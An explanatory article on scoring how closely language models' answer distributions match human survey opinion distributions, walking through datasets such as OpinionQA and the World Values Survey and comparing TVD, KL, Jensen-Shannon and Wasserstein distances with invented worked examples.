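# Measuring the distance between a language model's opinions and people's

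## What is compared when a model's opinions are scored against people's?

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants are language models with further training. People ask them many questions that have no correct answer, such as whether abortion should be legal, or whether a strong economy matters more than a good democracy. For questions like these, a survey can provide the share of a population that chose each answer. A researcher can obtain a corresponding set of shares from the model and measure how far apart the two sets are. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, call a close match "distributional alignment".

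Measuring this distance is useful to researchers who try out a questionnaire on a model before paying human respondents, and to those who use models in place of people in social simulations. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) mentions both uses. Other researchers want to know whose views a model's output resembles. Much of this work follows a procedure that *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out for American opinion polls.

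### From a survey to a score

1. Choose a question with fixed answer options, and a population: all American adults, say, or American Democrats, or people in Turkey.
2. Build the **human opinion distribution**, P, which is the share of that population choosing each option.
3. Put the same question to the model and turn its behaviour into a distribution over the same options. This is the **model distribution**, Q, and the procedure that produces it is the **readout method**. One can read off the probabilities the model gives to the answer labels (token probabilities), ask the question many times and count (repeated sampling), or ask the model to write down percentages (stated percentages).
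4. Compute a distance d(P, Q), a single number that is zero when the two distributions are identical.
5. Do this for every question and take the average.

Building P involves some arithmetic, because the people who answer a survey rarely mirror the population. Pollsters correct for this with weights. If respondent *h* has weight $w_h$, and the weights sum to one, then the share for option *k* is

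$$P(k) = \sum_h w_h \cdot [\,h \text{ chose } k\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the respondent chose that option and 0 otherwise. Suppose young people make up 30% of a country but only 20% of a survey's respondents, and that 60% of the young and 35% of everyone else choose "agree". The raw share is 40%. After weighting it is 42.5%. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, build P this way from Pew surveys of 12 Asian countries and territories. Where a survey has no weights, every respondent counts equally.

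The averaging comes last for a reason. Option A on a question about guns has nothing to do with option A on a question about marriage, so pooling answers across questions would mix unrelated things. With *n* questions the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(P_i, Q_i)$$

Papers differ on whether a lower or higher score means a closer match. Meister and colleagues report the average distance, so lower is closer. Santurkar and colleagues rescale the distance and subtract it from one, which reverses the direction.

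### Why not compare the most common answers?

Suppose 55% of people answer "yes" to a question and 45% answer "no". If the score only measures whether a model's most common answer matches people's, a model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score, even though it never gives the answer that 45% of people chose. A model that answers "yes" 45% of the time and "no" 55% of the time gets a zero, although it is only ten percentage points off on each option. Comparing whole distributions is more sensible because it ranks the second model closer to people than the first, which is 45 points off on each option.

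This problem occurs in practice. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. They compared the model with each political group's real distribution of answers, and with an exaggerated version that put nearly all the probability on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers seemed to converge on the exaggerated versions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Comparing only top answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats.

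Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found the same thing in a model from Anthropic, in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. The share of people who chose the economy was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia.

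The top answer can still be worth comparing, because many systems use "greedy decoding": they always emit the most probable text, so users only ever see that answer. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of European survey questions, uses the majority answer across repeated calls to each model for ease of reporting and puts the variation between calls in an appendix. The majority answer is a reasonable summary of what a model tends to answer, but it can't show whether the model reproduces disagreement among people.

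### Where the human answers come from

Three bodies of survey data recur in this literature.

Santurkar and colleagues built the **OpinionQA** dataset from 15 polls by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew ran the polls between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing pool of about 10,000 people recruited from a random sample of home addresses. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to genetic engineering. Because Pew releases individual answers along with each person's age, religion, income and other traits, researchers can compute P for the whole country or for any of 60 demographic groups. Results for small groups need some care because the polls drew between 2,524 and 10,221 responses each, and a group that makes up 1% of the smallest poll supplies about 25 people.

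**GlobalOpinionQA** makes the same comparison across countries. Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Here P is a country's distribution of answers. Their formula uses plain counts, dividing the number of people in a country who chose an option by the number who answered the question.

**The World Values Survey** is also used on its own. This international research project repeats a long questionnaire on values in successive waves, and the seventh is the latest in this data. Each country's team must draw a nationally representative random sample of at least 1,200 adults. Liu and colleagues use the survey for 66 countries and regions.

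All of these are snapshots, so a model queried in 2026 may be compared with a P from 2017, and any change in public opinion since then can raise or lower its score. Papers also tend to use only part of a dataset. Meister and colleagues drew 100 OpinionQA questions from a subset on which groups often disagree, while *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) used 158 questions related to gender. Two scores "on OpinionQA" may therefore be based on few of the same questions, and Merzlyakova and colleagues warn against comparing their results directly with the original ones.

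### Refusals and "don't know"

Most survey questions include an option for not giving an opinion, usually "Refused" or "Don't know". Santurkar and colleagues delete the refusal option from both the model's and people's answer distributions, rescale the rest to sum to one, and compare refusal rates separately. They do this because refusing has no natural place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They do place hedging answers on the scale, putting "neither good nor bad" at 1.5 when "very good" is 1 and "very bad" is 2.

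In a separate comparison of refusals, people refused about 1.5% of the time and text-davinci-003 about 2%, but several older or less heavily trained models put 13% to 21% of their probability on refusal. A model that spread its probability evenly over five answer letters would put 20% on "Refused" without any tendency to decline, so these higher figures should not be read as reluctance to answer.

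The alternative is to keep "don't know" and "refused" as answers. Durmus and colleagues include "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" among the lettered options in the questions they print. Merzlyakova and colleagues keep "Refused" in the distribution when they compute the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure that ignores the order of the options. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose 10% of people answer "don't know", the model never does, and its answers are distributed exactly like those of the other 90%. The distance is zero if "don't know" is deleted, but greater than zero if it is kept. Deleting it restricts the comparison to people who gave an opinion, which is fine as long as the paper states this.

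Researchers who collect free-text answers must also sort them into the survey's categories. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* maps answers to the scale where possible and tabulates refusals separately. In their free-text condition, Merzlyakova and colleagues use a second model to sort the answers, and its "Refused" category also includes answers that fit none of the options. A refusal rate measured this way depends partly on how the second model classifies answers.

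### What the model is asked for

A model's training affects how its opinions compare with people's. A **base model** has learned only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of documents. A **post-trained model** is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Santurkar and colleagues tested four models that they classed as base and five that were post-trained. OpenAI's post-trained models matched the American public less well than its base models did, although the further training was meant to bring models closer to people.

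The other is the prompt, because the same survey question can carry quite different requests.

*Default answers.* The model receives only the question. Q then describes the model's output when it hasn't been told whom to speak for, and one can compare it with any population. Santurkar and colleagues call this "LM opinions" but add that they don't regard models as having opinions of their own.

Some studies score the answers a model gives when prompted to respond as a member of a group, for instance as a Democrat. This is called **steering**. Santurkar and colleagues tried three forms: a previous survey question with the group's answer filled in, a short free-text biography, and a direct instruction to pretend. Shankar and colleagues open the prompt with "You are a citizen of ...". Meister and colleagues also test "few-shot" steering, in which the prompt shows the group's real distributions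 on five similar questions. In Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 experiments, steering improved most models modestly and left the gaps between groups in place. Even this result may overstate the benefit, because the score used whichever of the three prompts worked best on each question, which can only be known after seeing the human answers.

A model can be scored on its estimate of a group's answers, such as what share of Democrats would choose each option. This is a factual question, and a good pollster could get it right without sharing any of the group's views. Meister and colleagues gave the same task to crowd workers as a human baseline.

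Success at one of these requests doesn't carry over to another. Meister and colleagues found that models described a group's distribution more accurately than they simulated it. Liu and colleagues prompted three models to predict a group's opinions, then compared the answer with the highest stated percentage to the answer with the highest token probability. On average the two differed for 37% of World Values Survey questions. A model can apparently estimate a country's opinions fairly well, yet choose an answer other than the one it rated most common when it has to pick one for that country.

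Real prompts often don't make clear whether the model should play one person or guess what is typical. Durmus and colleagues' prompt, "How would someone from [country] answer the following question", could mean either. With Russia in the blank, their model gave a probability of 73.9% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable and 0.5% to the answer that it is acceptable. About 31% of Russians gave the first answer and 42.1% the second. The model missed both the most common Russian answer and the spread of Russian opinion.

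### A worked example

The following question and its numbers are invented. A town asks its residents whether to close the centre to cars on Sundays, and they choose from four ordered answers. Four models answer the same question.

| Answer | People (P) | Model A | Model B | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly support | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Somewhat support | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |
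| 3. Somewhat oppose | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4. Strongly oppose | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

Model U gives every option the same share without using any information about the town. This makes it a useful baseline, because a model that scores no better than U has added nothing. Model C always gives the same answer, much as text-davinci-003 did on most survey questions.

One number that separates these models before any comparison with people is **entropy**, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. For a distribution over *m* options it is

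$$H(P) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} P(k)\,\log P(k)$$

where an option with zero probability contributes nothing. Dividing by log *m* puts it on a scale from 0, when all the weight is on one option, to 1, when every option is equally common. On that scale the residents come out at 0.92, model A at 0.88, model B at 0.99, model U at 1 and model C at 0. The contrast with people can be nearly as stark outside invented examples. Liu and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.766 for people on the World Values Survey, against 0.17 to 0.51 for the token probabilities of three post-trained models.

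Entropy does not depend on *which* options hold the weight. Model C's entropy would still be 0 if it always answered "strongly oppose", and model B's is close to the residents' although it puts three times as much weight on "strongly oppose". Comparing where the weight falls requires a distance between P and Q. Models A and B show why the choice of distance matters. Both put 0.20 less on "strongly support" than the residents do, but model A adds it to "somewhat support", the next option, while model B adds it to "strongly oppose", at the far end of the scale.

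## How do total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon measure the gap?

Total variation distance, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance all compare P and Q one option at a time. None of them uses the order of the options, so shuffling the rows of the Sunday traffic table wouldn't change any of the three results. They differ in how heavily an error on a rare answer counts, and in what happens when a distribution gives an option zero probability.

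### Total variation distance

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each option. The sum is halved because each misplaced percentage point appears in it twice, once at the option that has too much and once at the option that has too little. Total variation ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

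Model A differs from the residents by 0.20 on each of the first two options and matches them on the rest, so its TVD is 0.20. Model B's TVD is also 0.20. Model U differs by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, which also gives 0.20. Model C's TVD is 0.70, because it always gives the same answer and 70% of residents gave a different one.

TVD also determines how well a judge can tell the model's answers from residents' answers. If a coin flip decides whether the judge sees an answer from a random resident or from the model, the judge can guess the source correctly with probability at most (1 + TVD)/2. That is 60% for models A, B and U and 85% for model C.

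*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that covers 45 models, uses TVD to score how much closer a model comes to people than a uniform distribution does. On this question, neither A nor B would show any improvement over U, because all three have the same TVD. Some papers leave out the factor of one half in TVD. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares a model's answers with national results from the World Values Survey, reports the sum of the differences as an "L1 distance". This is twice the TVD, so model A would get 0.40.

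### KL divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, uses ratios instead of differences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k)\,\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

KL divergence takes the logarithm of people's share divided by the model's share for each option, then averages these logarithms using people's shares as weights. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats.

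For model A, "strongly support" has a ratio of 0.40/0.20 = 2, whose base-2 logarithm is 1, so it contributes 0.40 × 1 = 0.400. "Somewhat support" has a ratio of 0.6 and contributes 0.30 × (−0.737) = −0.221. The other two options match and contribute nothing, which leaves 0.179 bits. Model B scores 0.242 and model U scores 0.154, lower than either. (Flat distributions often do well on measures like this.)

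B does worse than A because its misplaced probability went to an answer that few people chose, not because that answer is at the far end of the scale. If 10% of residents had chosen "somewhat support" and 30% "strongly oppose", and each model had still moved 0.20 from "strongly support" to the same option as before, A would have done worse, scoring 0.242 to B's 0.179.

Suppose four of ten residents strongly support the closure, three somewhat support it, two somewhat oppose it and one strongly opposes it. The probability of these ten answers under each distribution is the product of their individual probabilities. The residents' own distribution makes the answers 3.5 times as likely as model A does, 2.9 times as likely as model U does and 5.3 times as likely as model B does. KL is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio divided by the number of answers, so model A's KL of 0.179 corresponds to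 a ratio of $2^{10 \times 0.179}$, or about 3.5.

KL depends on which distribution comes first. The "forward" KL, KL(P‖Q), puts people's distribution first. The "reverse" KL, KL(Q‖P), puts the model's first and weights the logarithms by the model's shares. The reverse KL is 0.168 for A, 0.176 for U and 0.275 for B, so A is now closer to people than U is.

Forward KL grows when a model misses answers that people give, and reverse KL grows when it gives answers that people don't. Model C shows the difference best. Its forward KL is infinite because it assigns zero probability to answers that 70% of residents gave. Its reverse KL is only 1.74 because every answer it gives is one that 30% of residents also gave. *Measuring the Machine* uses KL as its main measure because it is sensitive to missed minority answers.

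**Zeros.** A language model's token probabilities are never exactly zero, but zeros can still get into Q. An answer may never turn up in a limited number of samples, the model may write "0%", or the researcher may have only the most probable tokens to work with. The usual remedy is smoothing, or a floor: give every option some minimum probability. The choice of floor then largely decides the KL. Here is model C with three different floors under its empty options:

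| Minimum probability | KL(P‖Q), bits | TVD | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.82 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.13 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.11 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

One such question can sharply raise a model's average KL. If a model scores 0.20 on 99 questions and 12.11 on the hundredth, its average rises from 0.20 to 0.32. To interpret a paper's KL scores, readers need to know what floor it used.

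In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) take the 200 most probable next tokens and give any answer label not among them the lowest score in that set. This floor depends on where the list is cut off and can differ from question to question. It does limited harm here because they don't score with KL.

### Why forward KL is the usual training loss

Its sensitivity to missed answers makes KL awkward as a score but useful for training. Suppose *n* people answer a question, so that *nP(k)* of them choose option *k*. The log-likelihood of their answers, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all of them together, is

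$$\sum_k nP(k)\log Q(k) = -n\,\big[\,H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\,\big]$$

H(P), the entropy of people's answers, doesn't depend on the model, so maximising the likelihood of the individual answers is equivalent to minimising the forward KL. Language models already learn to predict text by maximising likelihood, so this needs no new training method.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on 3,229 Pew questions. Each prompt gives a group and a question, and the loss is the forward KL from the group's answer shares to the model's probabilities for the answer letters. They chose this direction because it pushes the model to give probability to every answer that is common in the data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) applies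 the same loss to whole countries.

One can also build the training data by keeping only the most common answer, which discards the minority's answers, or by repeating each answer in proportion to how many people gave it. By the equation above, the second method has the same optimum as the forward KL. Zhao and colleagues do something similar in one of their comparison methods, sampling training answers according to the group's shares.

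The reverse KL would cause problems with small groups. If nobody in a group of 25 chose an option, P is zero for that option, and the reverse KL is infinite whenever the model gives it any probability. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) nevertheless writes its loss with the model's distribution first, while citing the two papers above for the same approach. This may be a notation error, but a reader who implemented the formula as printed would train on a different objective.

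### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

The Jensen-Shannon divergence gets rid of both the direction and the infinities by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon *distance* is the square root of this.

For model A, the midpoint between the model's distribution and the residents' is (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.0415 bits for the residents and 0.0440 bits for the model. The average of the two, 0.043 bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.207, is the Jensen-Shannon distance.

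| | Model A | Model B | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| KL(P‖Q), bits | 0.179 | 0.242 | 0.154 | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P), bits | 0.168 | 0.275 | 0.176 | 1.74 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, base 2 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.493 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.207 | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.702 |

Swapping P and Q leaves the midpoint M and the average unchanged, so Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric. It is also bounded. M(k) is half of P(k) plus half of Q(k), so it is at least half of P(k). The ratio P(k)/M(k) is therefore at most 2, and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. The same is true for Q, so the average of the two KL terms can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when P and Q have no answer in common.

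In the guessing game, the judge starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether an answer came from a resident or the model. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of that uncertainty that one answer removes, which is 0.04 bits for model A and 0.49 bits for model C.

Taking the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence makes it obey the triangle inequality, as a mathematical distance must. Under this rule, a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The divergence itself breaks the rule. On a yes/no question, the divergence between "everyone answers yes" and "everyone answers no" is 1, but each is only 0.311 from an even split, so going through the even split adds up to 0.62. With square roots, the two legs are 0.558 each and add up to 1.12, which is longer than the direct distance of 1.

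### From ChaosNLI to GlobalOpinionQA

An early use of Jensen-Shannon distance to compare models with divided human judgments came from natural language inference, a task in which a person reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Datasets for this task had usually kept only the majority label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items to create **ChaosNLI**. Some items split people evenly. For example, one text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty annotators chose "definitely correct" and fifty chose "neither".

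Nie and colleagues then compared the label shares with the probabilities from language models of the time, such as BERT and RoBERTa. They used Jensen-Shannon distance as their primary measure because it is symmetric, bounded and a true distance, and also reported KL. The two measures often disagree. On the part of the data where people choose the likelier of two explanations, BERT-base had the same Jensen-Shannon distance as a baseline with equal probabilities, 0.321, but its KL was 3.80, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. This is probably because BERT-base gave almost all the probability to one answer on items where many people chose the other. The best-scoring model also depended on the measure. RoBERTa-large had the lowest Jensen-Shannon distance, while the smaller RoBERTa-base had the lowest KL.

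On one of the three parts, no model came closer to people than the equal-probability baseline on either measure. The model with the lowest accuracy on the majority label there also had the lowest KL of any model, so accuracy did not indicate how close a model was to people.

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues applied the same measure to opinions about politics and values with GlobalOpinionQA. They defined a model's similarity to a country as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions, and noted that other measures could be used instead. They tested one Anthropic chat model under three conditions.

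When the model received the questions as written, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the training data is mostly English and the human feedback came mainly from North Americans. When the prompt asked how someone from a named country would answer, the answers moved closer to those of people there, though sometimes by drawing on stereotypes.

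The third condition put the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but this did not bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. With questions in Russian, its answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. The model translated the questions itself, so poor translation could have explained the result, but native speakers rated a sample of the translations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Shuffling the answer options left the main conclusions largely unchanged.

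These results are now old and concern one model. A later study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), gives some reason for caution about reading a ranking of countries as a list of the model's allegiances. It found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored almost the same for each of the six countries it matched best, and interpreted this as a sign of an "average" view across countries. Those six countries also resemble one another. Under any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, two countries that are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1 in their distance from a model, so some of the similarity in scores would appear whatever the model answered.

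Researchers still use Jensen-Shannon distance for this dataset. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the primary measure for four open models and 131 countries. When the prompt gave only the country's name, the models' average distances ranged from 0.32 to 0.42. The paper's own method, which averages predictions over many simulated viewpoints within demographic groups, reduced them to between 0.27 and 0.29.

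They also retrained the four models with the forward KL loss from *Specializing Large Language Models* and tested them on questions that were not in the training set. Three came closer to people than with simple prompting, and the best scored 0.217. The fourth got worse, from 0.394 to 0.539. A good training loss evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on new questions, although the researchers were promoting a competing method of their own.

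### How one comparison becomes eight scores

Wu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues use "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon distance. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which compares models' labels for political speeches with human annotators' labels, uses it for the divergence, without the square root. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) also omits the root but specifies base-2 logarithms. Natural logarithms are equally valid, and they lower the maximum from 1 to 0.693 for the divergence and 0.833 for the distance. Some papers subtract the result from one to get a similarity.

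All the numbers in each column below come from a single pair of distributions:

| Reported quantity | People and model A | People and model C |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence, base 2 | 0.043 | 0.493 |
| Divergence, natural log | 0.030 | 0.342 |
| Distance, base 2 | 0.207 | 0.702 |
| Distance, natural log | 0.172 | 0.585 |
| 1 − divergence, base 2 | 0.957 | 0.507 |
| 1 − divergence, natural log | 0.970 | 0.658 |
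| 1 − distance, base 2 | 0.793 | 0.298 |
| 1 − distance, natural log | 0.828 | 0.415 |

Model A could have a similarity of 0.97 in one paper and 0.79 in another. Durmus and colleagues' definition of their metric specifies the Jensen-Shannon distance but not the base of the logarithm, so model A's similarity under it could be either 0.793 or 0.828.

For a single question, a reader who knows the conventions can convert a Jensen-Shannon divergence into a distance by taking its square root. This doesn't work for scores averaged over several questions, because the average of square roots is generally not the square root of the average. The German study reports an average divergence of 0.47 between GPT-5 and the study's annotators. With base-2 logarithms, the average distance could be anything from 0.47 to 0.69. The choice between distance and divergence can also reverse a ranking. A model with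 distances of 0.4 and 0.4 on two questions has a higher average distance than one with 0.1 and 0.6 (0.40 against 0.35), but a lower average divergence (0.16 against 0.185).

A paper can also use more than one logarithm base. For a uniform guess over three labels, the average KL equals log 3 minus the average entropy of people's labels. On one part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues report an average KL of 0.546 for this guess and an average entropy of 0.80. These numbers are consistent only if the KL is in nats and the entropy is in bits.

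Shankar and colleagues name the Jensen-Shannon *divergence* in their text and the *distance* in a figure caption, and they call the result an "alignment score" although lower values mean a closer match. They report a second measure beside it, the **Hellinger distance**:

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(\sqrt{P(k)} - \sqrt{Q(k)}\big)^2}$$

Total variation is symmetric, runs from 0 to 1 and needs no logarithms, so there is no base to choose. It behaves much like the Jensen-Shannon distance, with values of 0.173 for model A, 0.210 for B, 0.168 for U and 0.673 for C.

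The square of the Hellinger distance is never larger than the TVD, so it can help check published numbers. For one small Llama model and the population of Taiwan, Shankar and colleagues report a Hellinger distance of 0.86 and a "representativeness" of 0.95 out of 1. Representativeness is based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the answers. A Hellinger distance of 0.86 implies a TVD of at least 0.74. On a four-point scale, moving that much probability by even one step would lower representativeness to 0.75 or less. The two figures probably describe different questions, since the paper reports high representativeness for non-religious questions and plots the Jensen-Shannon results for religious ones.

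## What changes when the answers have an order?

Both models misplaced 20 percentage points, but model A's went to the next answer and model B's went to the far end of the scale, so most people would call B's error worse. The **Wasserstein distance** multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it travels along the scale, so it counts B's error as three times as large as A's. It is also called the "earth mover's distance", after the image of shovelling one heap of earth into the shape of another.

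### Counting what crosses each boundary

The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. When the answers lie along a line, we can calculate it using only addition. Consider the boundary between "somewhat support" and "somewhat oppose". The support side has 70% of the residents but only 50% of model B's answers, so any rearrangement must move at least 20% of the probability across the boundary. Each crossing is one step. The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so the total movement can't be less than the sum of these gaps.

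It needn't be higher either. Line up both distributions from the supportive end, match the first 1% of one with the first 1% of the other, then the second 1%, and so on. Nothing then crosses a boundary in one direction while something else crosses back. Writing $F_P(k)$ for the cumulative share, which is the share of people who chose option *k* or an earlier one, the distance for *m* options is

$$W(P,Q) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1} |F_P(k) - F_Q(k)|$$

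The sum stops before the last option because both cumulative shares are 1 there. Dividing by *m* − 1 makes the largest possible distance 1, which occurs when all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other.

| Cumulative share | People | Model A | Model B | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Options 1–2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
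| Options 1–3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sum of gaps to people | | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Wasserstein distance** | | **0.067** | **0.200** | **0.167** | **0.267** |

TVD gave A, B and U the same score, and Jensen-Shannon put U slightly ahead of A. Wasserstein puts A first by a wide margin.

TVD sets limits on this number, because each bit of probability that has to move travels at least one step and at most *m* − 1. The Wasserstein distance therefore lies between TVD/(*m* − 1) and TVD. Model A is at the bottom of that range and model B at the top. (With only two options the range closes up and the two distances are equal.)

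Model C, which always answers "somewhat support", benefits most from the change. Its TVD is three and a half times B's, but its Wasserstein distance is only a third larger than B's. "Somewhat support" is the residents' median answer, and a model that always gives the same answer gets its lowest possible Wasserstein distance by choosing the median. If model C always answered "strongly oppose", its Wasserstein distance would be 0.667.

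### Santurkar and colleagues' metric

The Wasserstein distance became a standard choice for opinion surveys through OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues rejected KL and TVD because both ignore the order of the answers, which is the fault that models A and B expose. They numbered the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, dropped refusals, and gave hedging answers such as "neither" the mean of the other numbers. Their alignment score for *n* questions is

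$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - W(P_i,Q_i)\big)$$

with W scaled as above. A score of 1 is a perfect match. When P covers the whole American public, they call the result "representativeness". On the Sunday traffic question, model A would score 0.933, U 0.833, B 0.800 and C 0.733.

*W* has to be divided by the length of the scale. For answers numbered 1 to *m*, the length is *m* − 1. But if "very good" is 1, "very bad" is 2 and "neither" is 1.5, the length is 1, even though there are three options. Dividing by 3 − 1 = 2 would halve every distance on that question.

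The main results are now mostly of historical interest because they concern models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had released by early 2023. According to the news summary *AI Political Opinions Differ From Most Americans*, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.791 against the American public and the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.7. Santurkar and colleagues also scored groups of Americans against the whole public. The average group scored 0.949 and the most distant one 0.865, so both models were further from the public than any group was. The paper's abstract compares the typical gap between models and demographic groups to the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and lists people over 65 and widowed people among those whose views the models reflected poorly. Santurkar and colleagues also confirmed earlier observations that some models trained on human feedback lean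 left.

A score of 0.7 is a weaker match than it sounds. On a four-option question, it means that the model's probability has to move 0.9 of a step on average to match people's answers, which is nearly the whole way from one answer to the next. Scores below 0.5 are also hard to get. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers, or always gives the exact middle answer, scores at least 0.5 on any question, even if every person chose the same extreme answer. A score of 0.7 is therefore less impressive than it would be if a model that knew nothing scored 0.

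### How far apart are the answers?

Numbering the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 makes every step the same length, and nothing in the survey establishes that. The step from "somewhat support" to "somewhat oppose" changes sides, so one could reasonably make it longer than the step from "strongly" to "somewhat". One could also argue that people with strong views are further from everyone else. With unequal steps, the Wasserstein distance multiplies the gap at each boundary by the width of that step, then divides by the length of the whole scale:

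| Positions of the four answers | Model A | Model B | Model U | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (equal steps) | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 (middle step doubled) | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 (outer steps doubled) | 0.080 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.260 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 (only support or oppose counts) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |

The scores change little until the last row, where model A gets a perfect score because it has the right totals for support and opposition. Model B's score doesn't change, because its gap is 0.20 at every boundary. Model A scores better than U unless the first step takes up more than three quarters of the scale, which would be hard to defend. Equal spacing is an acceptable assumption for a question like this, and trying a second spacing takes a few minutes.

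Hedging answers are more troublesome. Merzlyakova and colleagues print an OpinionQA item that asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest and ethical. The answers are "Men are better", "Women are better" and "No difference". Suppose 30% of people choose men, 30% women and 40% no difference. One invented model never answers "women" and another never answers "men", and each gives the missing 30% to "no difference":

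| Position of "no difference" | Model that never answers "women" | Model that never answers "men" |
|---|---|---|
| Last, as printed (1, 2, 3) | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| In the middle (1, 2, 1.5) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both models have a TVD of 0.30. If we number the answers in the order printed, leaving out "men" counts as twice as bad as leaving out "women", only because Pew listed men first. Santurkar and colleagues remove that asymmetry by placing the no-difference answer in the middle. This assumes that a person who sees no difference stands halfway between the two sides. The answer is scored 1.5 whether that person thought hard about the question or doesn't care.

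The middle position also favours models that hedge, because a middle answer is never more than half the scale away from anybody's. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, for example, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three open models a World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", which people answer from 1 to 10. They prompted the models to answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, and asked 100 times for each profile. When Bielik-11B, a Polish model, answered as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 90% of its answers were 5. The most common answer among real men in that group was 10, which 37% gave.

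The Wasserstein distance here is 0.365, or 3.3 steps out of a possible nine. That looks moderate, even though the model missed nearly all the variety in the group. The distance also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made, because a model that stays near the middle of the scale and one that always gives the most devout answer can get about the same score. Americans as a whole have a mean answer of 6.7, so a model that answered 10 every time would be (10 − 6.7)/9 = 0.367 away from them.

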